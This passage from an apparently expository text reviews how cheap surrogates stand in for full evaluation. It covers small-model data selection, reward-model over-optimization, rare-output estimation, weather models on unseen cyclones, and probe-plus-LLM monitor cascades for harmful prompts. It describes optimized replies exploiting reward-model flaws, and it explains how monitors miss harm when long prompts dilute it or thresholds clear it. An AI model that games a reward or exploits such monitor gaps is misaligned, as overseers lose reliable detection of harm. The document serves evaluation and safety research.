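AI developers face a similar choice in deciding what text to train a large model on. They can't afford to train a full-size model on every candidate dataset, so they train small models and choose the dataset that produces the best one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to the right choice. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights, on each of 25 data recipes (combinations of sources and filtering rules), with three random seeds. The target was the 1-billion-weight models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

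Ranking the 25 recipes by the scores of models with 150 million weights identified the better recipe in about 80 per cent of the 300 possible pairs. The number of training tokens was proportional to the number of weights, so computation grew with the square of the model's size. Each small run therefore needed about 2 per cent of the computation of a full-size run, and all 25 together would need little more than half.

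A pairwise score of 80 per cent does not determine the regret. A ranking that put the worst recipe first and the other 24 in perfect order would get 276 of the 300 pairs right, or 92 per cent, but a developer who used it would choose the worst recipe. However, many of the wrong pairs may be near ties. For some recipes, the standard deviation of full-size accuracy between seeds was as much as 2 percentage points, so small differences between recipes mean little.

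How well small models predict the better recipe depends on the benchmark and the measure. Runs with a hundred-thousandth of the computation could predict the better recipe for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, remained unpredictable until nearly full size. On two programming benchmarks, the small models almost never produced correct answers, so their accuracy was almost no use for choosing between recipes. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that the small models assigned to the correct answer, about 80 per cent of the pairwise choices were right. The same change did not help predict accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks. They also tried eight versions of fitting trends across several sizes, and none was better than ranking at one size for the same computation.

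Magnusson and colleagues trained both the small and the large models with settings that depended on size but not on the recipe. Developers usually tune the settings to the chosen data, and Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this tuning can change which data is best. The most important setting was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. At one common rate, a model with 125 million weights did better when trained on the DCLM dataset than on a version with more of the duplicates removed, but at a slightly higher rate the order reversed.

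A single training step shows how this can happen. To a second-order approximation, a step with learning rate η lowers the loss (the model's prediction error) by

aη − cη²,

where a measures how well the data points the weights in a useful direction, and c measures how much the curvature of the loss takes back. Suppose recipe A has a = 3 and c = 10, and recipe B has a = 2 and c = 2. At η = 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.20 and B by 0.18. At η = 0.2, A still lowers it by 0.20, but B lowers it by 0.32.

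Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a very low learning rate, where only *a* matters. They ranked 23 recipes using the small model, then using a model with 1 billion weights that was tuned separately for each recipe. At a standard learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the two rankings differed greatly. At a tiny rate, which the paper gives as 10⁻⁵ in one place and 10⁻⁶ in another, their rank correlation was above 0.95.

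The one-step calculation explains why rankings change with the learning rate, but not why the low-rate ranking should be right. In the example above, A is better at very low rates, but when each recipe uses its best rate, B lowers the loss by 0.50 and A by only 0.225. Support for the method therefore comes from the experiments and from a proof for a simplified kind of network as its width grows. The experiments are encouraging, but they measured loss on held-out text and used models with at most 1 billion weights.

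### When a small run is too small

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, looked for the size at which small models stop being useful. They trained models on ten datasets and compared their losses with those of a 760-million-weight reference model. The losses of a model that used 175 times less computation mostly tracked the reference model's closely. A model that used 370 times less still did so on four of six tests, but not on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering datasets. Each correlation is based on only ten training datasets. On two benchmarks, even small models that did no better than guessing had losses that closely tracked the reference model's.

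Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to select individual training examples for the reference model. The benefit began to fall once the small model used four times less computation than the reference, although the selected data remained much better than random data. The two experiments differ, so the thresholds of 4 and 175 aren't directly comparable. But one would expect such a gap if selecting from a large pool of examples exposed errors that had little effect on a correlation across ten datasets.

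König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, conclude that experiments on small models can't by themselves establish whether their results carry over to large ones, so researchers have to check with larger runs. They cite a developer that accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from runs that used 1,000 times less computation, but also several studies in which such predictions failed when the training data changed. This method can't predict an ability that appears only above a certain size, because the smaller models don't have it.

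This is the division of work that Ma and Zhao recommend. A developer can use small runs to reduce 25 recipes to three, then compare those three in larger runs. The larger runs would also check the small runs' results, though checking only the three winners can detect little more than a gross failure.

### Training against a learned reward

Selection is even stronger when a developer trains a model to maximise a surrogate's score. For instance, to make a language model more helpful, developers collect people's judgements about which of two replies is better. They use these to fit a reward model, a surrogate for the people's judgement that can score any reply. They then adjust the language model's weights so that its replies score higher.

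A gentler way to use the reward model is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n replies and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the replies' true quality and the reward model's errors are both normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 1 reply in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and outscores every ordinary reply, even though its true quality is −3.

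| Replies per question | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw | Winner's average quality | Average quality without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.73 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.79 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | −0.89 | 2.72 |

The last column shows the ordinary optimizer's curse, in which the winner is overrated but choosing from more replies still improves it. With the flaw, choosing from more replies eventually makes the winner worse, which researchers call reward over-optimization. A check on 1,000 random replies would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the flaw.

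Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, so that full evaluations cost little, and fitted smaller reward models to its verdicts. As they optimised against a small reward model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, reached a peak and fell. They described the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of replies has moved from the original one. For best-of-n selection, the true improvement was close to

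d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and is gone by d = α/β. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 replies. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted was d(α − β ln d). Larger reward models and more training comparisons allowed more improvement before the fall.

Training can raise the reward model's score much further than best-of-n selection can, because it changes which replies the model writes. A reply that originally had a 1 in a billion chance can become common. As training continues, the scored replies also become less like those the developer used to fit the reward model, so an audit of the original replies no longer applies.

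One remedy is to limit how far the model moves from its starting point, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping early. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that such a penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A model can then earn a very high average reward by giving a small share of its probability to replies with enormous scores, which barely changes the divergence and does not improve true quality. The reward models they examined did not appear to have such heavy tails.

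Another remedy is to fit several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that a bad reply gets a high score only if every model overrates it. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that this practically eliminated the problem in best-of-n selection, and that reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty. But Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce the problem without removing it, because reward models fitted to the same data can share the same errors.

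Developers can also collect new judgements on the replies the trained model now writes, and refit the reward model to them. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi studied repeated rounds of this in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Over-optimization tended to decrease from round to round, but so did the gains in performance. Ma and Zhao tested a similar approach in an artificial design task. They took perfect predictions, overstated some of them, and then corrected predictions one at a time with full evaluations. The surrogate passed their audit again after 50 to 530 corrections when they started with the highest predictions, but still failed after 6,400 when they corrected predictions at random.

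However, collecting labels only for the top scorers from the start can increase the total number needed. In another of Ma and Zhao's simulations, a surrogate fitted mainly to options it already rated highly needed 1,800 labels to become certifiable, while one fitted to random options needed 600. The first surrogate was fitted to too few of the options that might beat its current top scorers.

Ma and Zhao's guarantees extend to choosing among a fixed set of trained agents. A developer can use simulated episodes and learned rewards to decide which agents to try, as long as the final comparison uses only results from real episodes. The guarantees don't cover training, where a wrong reward changes the agent and so affects every later decision. Ma and Zhao list certifying even one improvement step in training as an open problem.

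## Unfamiliar inputs and rare events

A surrogate can agree with the full evaluation on 99.9 per cent of inputs and still miss every harmful case. Suppose an agent service handles a million requests a day and 100 of them lead to harm. The surrogate could disagree with the full evaluation on 1,000 of those requests, including all 100 harmful ones, and still agree on 99.9 per cent.

### How much a clean test rules out

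The calculation that gave 59 harmless cases for a 5 per cent false-alarm budget also puts a limit on any failure rate p. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

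After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. To lower this upper bound to one failure a day, a developer would need 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent, or nearly 1,600 failures a day. These are the highest rates that the test can't rule out, and the true rate may be much lower.

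The rule also limits what anyone can establish about a surrogate's detection rate, because only harmful cases count as trials. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a classifier misses fewer than 1 per cent of harmful requests, an operator must test it on about 300 harmful requests, and it must flag them all. If 0.01 per cent of requests are harmful, the operator would have to label about 3 million random requests to find 300 harmful ones, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes per request.

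A developer can avoid this work by writing harmful examples or having a language model write them. But if the examples differ from real attacks, 300 successes on them don't establish the detection rate for real attacks.

### Simplified transformers on unfamiliar text

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how well simplified copies of a transformer match the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small two-layer transformers on sequences of matched brackets, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. The second attention layer did this largely by matching nesting depths.

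An attention head compares a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, with a list for each earlier token, called a key. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

- They found the directions in which the keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training sequences, and discarded the rest.
- They grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
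- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token, instead of spreading it over several.

With only four of the original 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so an analyst who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the original. Another simplified version, which gave all the attention to one token, matched the original on new patterns. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time and this version did slightly better, so an analyst who relied on it would have overestimated the original.

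The reduced keys and queries preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but blurred the exact depth. If brackets are never nested more than two deep, that is enough to identify the depth, but with three levels, depths one and three look the same. The directions that vary most in familiar data may therefore leave out information the network needs on other inputs. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that the simplification could still drop a feature the network represents only weakly.

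Researchers found a similar loss of fidelity in larger transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified networks matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The effect was greatest for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. Simplifying one head that seems to copy such words reduced agreement on them to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting caused no noticeable loss, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reduce fidelity.

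These networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. More recent evidence is mixed. Sparse autoencoders, like transcoders, describe activations using a few active features. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a finding that autoencoders trained from different random starting points can learn different features, which limits their use as stand-ins for the full model. But Biderman and colleagues also cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across model sizes and stages of training. Broad descriptions of a network may therefore carry over better than detailed ones, though neither finding measures how much fidelity a replacement model loses on unfamiliar prompts.

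### A weather model that had never seen a strong cyclone

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test, because the true outcome eventually becomes known. Neural networks can now forecast the weather 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than the best physical simulations. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one such network, FourCastNet, could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

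They trained it on five versions of a global weather record for 1979 to 2015, with five random starting points for each, making 25 networks. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest kind, from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Full record | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong cyclones kept | About the same |
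| All Category 3 to 5 cyclones removed | Far too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed from the Western Pacific only | Some skill in the Western Pacific |
| Strong cyclones removed from the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

Removing the strong cyclones also removed about a quarter of the data. Networks trained without a random quarter did about as well as those trained on the full record, so the smaller dataset does not explain the failure.

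Sun and colleagues made 255 forecasts of 2023's Hurricane Lee with each version, by running its five networks from 51 slightly different starting conditions. A lower central pressure means a stronger storm, and they counted storms below 970 hectopascals as Category 5. Nearly all the forecasts from the version trained on the full record fell below that level. When strong cyclones were left out of training, every forecast predicted that the storm would first weaken and that its pressure would stay above 980 hectopascals for all five days.

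The usual measures of accuracy would not have revealed this problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones.

The networks did generalise from one ocean to another. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, networks trained without strong cyclones from that ocean did about as well as networks trained on all the data. But they could not generalise to tropical cyclones from storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the different physics of the two kinds of storm. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive storms outside the tropics, while heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones.

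A follow-up by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Around the city, 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, while the maximum for that area in the training data was 33. Two networks, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The training data included similar storms elsewhere with at least as much rain. When the researchers capped the rainfall of those storms at 30 millimetres and trained GraphCast further on the altered data, its forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimetres, though its global accuracy barely changed.

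That result suggests GraphCast had relied on the distant storms. It is less convincing evidence that the network can't extrapolate from weaker storms, because capping the rainfall also taught it that such storms never produce more than 30 millimetres. The cyclone experiment avoided this problem by removing strong storms instead of altering them.

Newer weather models have improved more on some measures than on others. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them with a leading physical model on 178 cyclones. One, FGN, forecast location better than the physical model for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms scored from 2025, but it tended to underestimate peak winds. The other two, GenCast and FourCastNet 3, differed by only about 1 per cent on a global score. Near cyclones, GenCast was 3 to 5 per cent better than FourCastNet 3 for most of the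 forecast period, but it underestimated peak winds more over roughly the first six days.

Different training data can reduce this weakness. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as general weather data. It forecast intensity better than specialised regional models did. But these newer results mostly concern kinds of storm that were in the models' training data, so they don't overturn the 2025 result about kinds that were missing from it.

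An operator can apply the design of the cyclone experiment to a classifier for agent actions. They could, for example, leave out every action that destroyed data, refit the classifier to the milder harms, and measure how many of the destructive actions it flags. Refitting a linear probe takes very little computation, whereas training one FourCastNet took about seven days on four processors. A poor result would show that the classifier can't be relied on to recognise severe harm from mild examples, though a good result would not guarantee that it detects other unseen harms.

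### Recognising inputs the surrogate can't handle

One response to unfamiliar inputs is to identify where the surrogate is accurate and use the full evaluation everywhere else. Shah (2021), in *Competence region estimation for black-box surrogate models*, defines a surrogate's competence by its fidelity. For cases where an analyst can obtain as many true answers as needed, Shah proposes an algorithm inspired by trust-region optimisation. Trust-region methods enlarge the region where they use an approximation when its predictions prove accurate, and shrink it when they don't.

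In Barton's queue, if the manager can tolerate an error of 3 units in the average wait, the quadratic is good enough for mean service times from about 0.68 to 0.96, only slightly wider than the range used to fit it, 0.70 to 0.95. Finding these limits requires knowing the true wait at many settings. This is easy for a queue with a known formula, but for an agent, each true answer may require an expert review.

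Shah also considers cases where true answers are scarce, and cases where there are none and the analyst has only the surrogate's own estimate of its uncertainty. The abstract gives no accuracy for any of these approaches. The forecasts of Hurricane Lee show how relying on the surrogate's own estimate can fail. All 255 forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones kept the storm's pressure above 980 hectopascals, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

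Another method is to flag any input with a value outside the range in the training data. This can miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar values. Before the Dubai flood, the northward wind and the humidity were each within their previous local ranges, but their combination brought an unprecedented amount of moisture. Sun and colleagues note that criteria based on combinations of variables are hard to evaluate when there are many variables.

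Simple range checks also raise too many false alarms in high dimensions. Suppose a monitor checks each of the 8,192 activations in one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, and each activation falls outside its usual range on 0.1 per cent of ordinary inputs. If the activations were independent, the monitor would flag 99.97 per cent of ordinary inputs. To keep false alarms to 1 per cent, the operator would have to widen each range until only about 1 ordinary value in 800,000 fell outside it. Real activations are correlated, so the actual figures would differ, but estimating such extreme limits would still take a lot of data.

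Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not solve the problem. Some of the cyclone forecasts began a day before the storm became stronger than anything in the training data, when the input was still familiar but the correct forecast was not. By contrast, the Dubai storm was unfamiliar for its location, but GraphCast forecast it well, so a detector based on local records would have sent it for an unnecessary full evaluation.

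### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Even on familiar kinds of input, a dangerous output may be too rare to appear in any test of practical size. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways to estimate how likely such rare outputs are without enormous samples. They used transformers with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of artificial text, such as random hexadecimal characters. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction.

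Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They found the true values by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

Importance sampling generates a rare event more often than it would normally occur, then gives each occurrence less weight to correct the estimate. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output only when a prompt contains two particular words, each with an independent probability of 1 in 1,000, so the output has a probability of 1 in a million. An analyst could instead generate prompts that contain each word half the time, so that a quarter of them trigger the output. These prompts are 500 × 500 = 250,000 times as common as they would be in ordinary sampling, so the analyst counts each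 one as 1/250,000 of an event. The estimate is ¼ × 1/250,000, or 1 in a million. With 100 prompts, its typical error would be about 17 per cent. Ordinary sampling would need about 33 million prompts to be as accurate.

The analyst usually doesn't know which words matter. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would affect the output, to make the relevant tokens more likely. One version treated each position in the text separately, but the other, which searched for combinations of tokens, did better on the larger models.

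Importance sampling fails if the search misses an important group of inputs. If a second, equally likely pair of words also triggered the output but the search missed it, the estimate would usually be half the true value. If the search finds nothing, the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. It is infeasible to find an input that produces a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability.

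Their alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's activations and doesn't require an example of the event. It splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 activations into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the token.

This treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be even if they are uncorrelated. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme on 1 input in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the token's probability is 1 in a million. If the same inputs make both parts extreme, it is 1 in 1,000, and if the extremes never coincide, it is zero.

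Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Both versions of importance sampling did better than quadratic logit decomposition, and all three did better than a constant estimate, which represented ordinary sampling. But the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which an auditor would not have.

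*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. On the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave estimates of zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the token, then copies and varies them to replace the ones it discarded. It repeats this until the surviving activations produce the token. If half survive each of 20 rounds, the estimated probability is 0.5²⁰, or about 1 in a million.

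The best method depended on how bad each kind of error was. When overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, the new method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models, and the two nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were much worse, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor who must avoid missing a catastrophic failure might therefore prefer quadratic logit decomposition, even where its estimates are less accurate.

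The new method can fail too, because it varies activations according to a fitted distribution that can be inaccurate at extreme values. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to this inaccuracy, most clearly on hexadecimal text. The method can also generate activations that no actual text would produce.

All these tests concerned a single output token in a small model, but a harmful action by an agent usually takes many tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe a method by Angell and colleagues (2026) that comes closer to that problem. It estimates how often a model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. The method alters activations to create an unsafe version of the model, samples from that version and corrects the result. This takes far fewer samples than ordinary testing, but it estimates the risk for one prompt rather than for all the prompts that users might send.

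### Forecasting from the highest-risk queries

A developer may have only a few thousand test queries but need to know how a model will behave over millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, measures how likely each query is to produce a harmful behaviour (its "elicitation probability"), instead of recording only whether it did so on one try. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a larger set of queries.

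The developer can calculate the elicitation probability for a particular harmful text, without seeing the model produce it, by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. If the text has ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.25, the product is about 1 in a million. Behaviour that can take many wordings is harder to assess, because the developer has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings or estimate the total by sampling. Parulekar and Liu suggest that methods like theirs could supply these estimates.

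Suppose a developer tests 10,000 queries. The hundredth-highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10 million, the tenth-highest is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 100,000. Each time the queries become ten times rarer, the probability rises tenfold. If that pattern continues, the highest probability among 10 million queries will be about 1 in 100. An ordinary test with one reply to each of the 10,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

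Small errors in the pattern grow as the forecast extends. If the probability really rises 8-fold or 12-fold at each step, the highest probability among 10 million queries will be about 0.5 or 1.7 per cent instead of the forecast 1 per cent. If it rises 20-fold, the forecast will be too low by a factor of eight. No probability can exceed 1, so a realistic method also has to let the curve flatten.

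The developer also has to assume that the test queries are a random sample of the ones users will send. If a new group of customers starts using the model for different tasks, the old sample may not contain their riskiest queries. Even without such a change, a sample can miss a separate cause of harm. Suppose 1 query in a million includes a file in an unusual format that makes the agent delete data half the time. A test of 10,000 queries has a 99 per cent chance of including no such file, and the developer could not detect the problem from the other queries' elicitation probabilities. Among 10 million queries, about ten would include such a file and about five would lead to a deletion.

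## Combining cheap predictions with full evaluation

An operator with a surrogate can usually still run full evaluations on some cases. For decisions about individual cases, such as whether to block a particular command, it makes sense to fully evaluate those where the surrogate is least certain. To estimate an average, such as the share of an agent's tasks that succeed, the operator can instead fully evaluate a random sample, measure the surrogate's average error on it, and use that error to correct the surrogate's average for the other cases.

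### Cascades

The arrangement for individual cases is a cascade. The operator sets two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, and treats each case x according to its surrogate score g(x):

- If g(x) ≤ t₁, clear the case.
- If g(x) ≥ t₂, flag it.
- Otherwise, run a costlier check and accept its verdict.

If the surrogate costs c₁ per case, the costlier check costs c₂, and a share p of cases score between the thresholds, the expected cost per case is

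c₁ + p × c₂.

Suppose the agent service that handles a million actions a day uses a language-model monitor costing 1 cent per action and a probe costing a ten-thousandth of that. Running the monitor on every action would cost $10,000 a day. If the probe checks every action and leaves 3 per cent undecided for the monitor, the cascade costs 0.0001 + 0.03 × 1 = 0.0301 cents per action, or $301 a day. The monitor accounts for $300 of that, so a cheaper probe would save at most $1 a day, while halving the share of undecided actions would save $150.

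The cascade saves money but misses some harmful actions. Suppose 10 of the 100 harmful actions score below t₁, so the cascade clears them without sending them to the monitor. If it catches 95 per cent of the other 90, its detection rate is 85.5 per cent, and even a perfect monitor could raise that only to 90. The operator can lower t₁ to clear fewer harmful actions, but this sends more actions to the monitor. If reducing the number wrongly cleared from 10 to 2 means sending 20 per cent of all actions to the monitor, the cost rises to about $2,000 a day. False alarms above t₂ also go uncorrected, but few actions score that high, so the operator can send those to the monitor as well for little extra money.

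These losses are also hard to notice. The cascade clears about 970,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, so a random check of 1,000 cleared actions has a 1 per cent chance of including a harmful one.

A cascade can still be more accurate than either the probe or the monitor alone. Suppose the probe is confident about 900 of 1,000 test cases and gets 9 of them wrong, while the monitor would get 18 wrong. On the 100 uncertain cases, the probe makes 35 mistakes and the monitor makes 12. The probe alone makes 44 mistakes, the monitor alone makes 30, and the cascade makes 9 + 12 = 21. This improvement depends on the probe's scores showing where it is likely to be wrong. If the operator sent a random tenth of the cases to the monitor instead, the total would be about 43.

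### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested cascades on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to classify because requests for help defending a computer system look very similar. The work informed the probes that Google now uses on its Gemini models.

The researchers trained most of their probes on about 3,200 prompts. They included no long ones because training on long prompts takes far more computation. Real users sometimes paste in whole codebases, so the test included prompts of up to about a million tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request appeared before, after or among large amounts of harmless code.

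When a probe averages over tokens, a long prompt can dilute the effect of one alarming token. If the alarming token in the earlier ten-token example appeared among 1,000 tokens instead, the attention probe's score would fall from 0.96 to 0.29. Using the highest token score avoids this, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 59 per cent of the time.

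Kramár and colleagues tried several compromises. One linear probe keeps a running average, giving each new token half the weight, and uses the highest value that average reaches. A MultiMax probe has several sets of coefficients, takes the highest token score for each set, and adds those scores. A rolling-window probe calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average.

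| Classifier | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Long attacks missed | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, running average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
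| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a monitor | 0.7% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The last column combines all the test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without training on any long prompts. So did a design from AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. That design had an error of 2.53 per cent and came from a search through about 2,500 designs.

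The plain linear probe would be a poor first stage for a cascade because it would probably score many of the long attacks too low for them to reach the language model.

Kramár and colleagues choose the thresholds by starting with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model. They then let the probe classify more and more of the prompts, working inward from the highest and lowest probe scores. At each step, they move in from whichever end adds the least error per language model call avoided. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

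The best cascade combined the rolling-window probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It called Flash on fewer than 10 per cent of prompts and had a lower error than Flash alone. Pairing the probe with the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results at every level of spending.

The paper's cost figures are for different configurations. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model. The one-fiftieth figure is for a cascade of the probe and Flash that still had a lower error than Flash alone. For the cascade with the lowest error, the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8 per cent in one place and about 3 per cent in another. If every prompt cost the same, sending 8 per cent to Flash would make the cascade about a twelfth as expensive as Flash alone, and sending 3 per cent would make it about a thirty-third as expensive. A cost of one-fiftieth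 would require sending 2 per cent. Long prompts cost more than short ones, which may account for part of the difference.

The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is weak, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap for most of the settings that Kramár and colleagues compared. The intervals also measure different kinds of uncertainty. A probe's interval shows how much its error would vary if the researchers trained another 100 copies from random starting points and picked the best, while Flash's reflects the limited number of test prompts. The researchers also used the test results to choose the best setting, which favours settings that did well by chance, though they consider this a minor problem because they varied only one parameter. There is much stronger evidence that a cascade can roughly match Flash at a small fraction of the cost, which is probably what matters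 most to an operator.

A cascade can be built inside a single probe, without a second model, as Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Linear Probes*. The program first calculates the score from an ordinary linear probe. If the score is between τ and 1 − τ, the program adds terms based on products of two activations, then three, and so on, until the score leaves that range. In the earlier example of bank transfers, if the four combinations of changed and unchanged records are equally common, the best linear probe gives every transfer a score of 0.5. All of them therefore go on to the next step, where the product x₁x₂ is enough to separate the suspicious transfers from the normal ones.

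Oldfield and colleagues trained the terms in order, freezing the earlier ones, so that the probe would work wherever the calculation stopped. On a large set of harmful and harmless prompts, the cascade did about as well as the full calculation while using, on average, only slightly more coefficients than a linear probe. But every step uses the same average of the activations over all tokens, so a harmful sentence in a million-token prompt would probably be as diluted at the last step as at the first.

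### Correcting an average

Suppose a company wants to know what share of an agent's replies are correct. Its experts check 200 randomly chosen replies, and a language model grades another 20,000. If half of all replies are correct, an estimate from the experts' results alone has a standard error of √(0.25/200), or about 0.035.

The judge's average over 20,000 replies has a standard error of only 0.0035, but this leaves out the judge's mistakes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can agree with experts at a high rate and still be seriously biased. If a judge agrees with the experts on 90 per cent of replies, its mistakes might cancel out, or they might all go the same way and put its average off by 10 percentage points. Having the judge mark more replies would not reduce this bias. By the 2ε bound, the judge could rank two agents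 wrongly even when their true success rates differed by nearly 20 percentage points.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the checked replies to measure the bias and remove it. The estimate is

(the judge's average on the unchecked replies) + (the average of the expert's mark minus the judge's mark on the checked replies),

where a mark is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Suppose the judge passes 51 per cent of the 20,000 unchecked replies. On the 200 checked ones it makes 20 mistakes, passing 11 incorrect replies and failing 9 correct ones. The average difference is (9 − 11)/200 = −0.01, so the corrected estimate is 50 per cent.

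With N unchecked replies and n checked ones, the variance of the estimate is

Var(judge's mark)/N + Var(expert's mark − judge's mark)/n.

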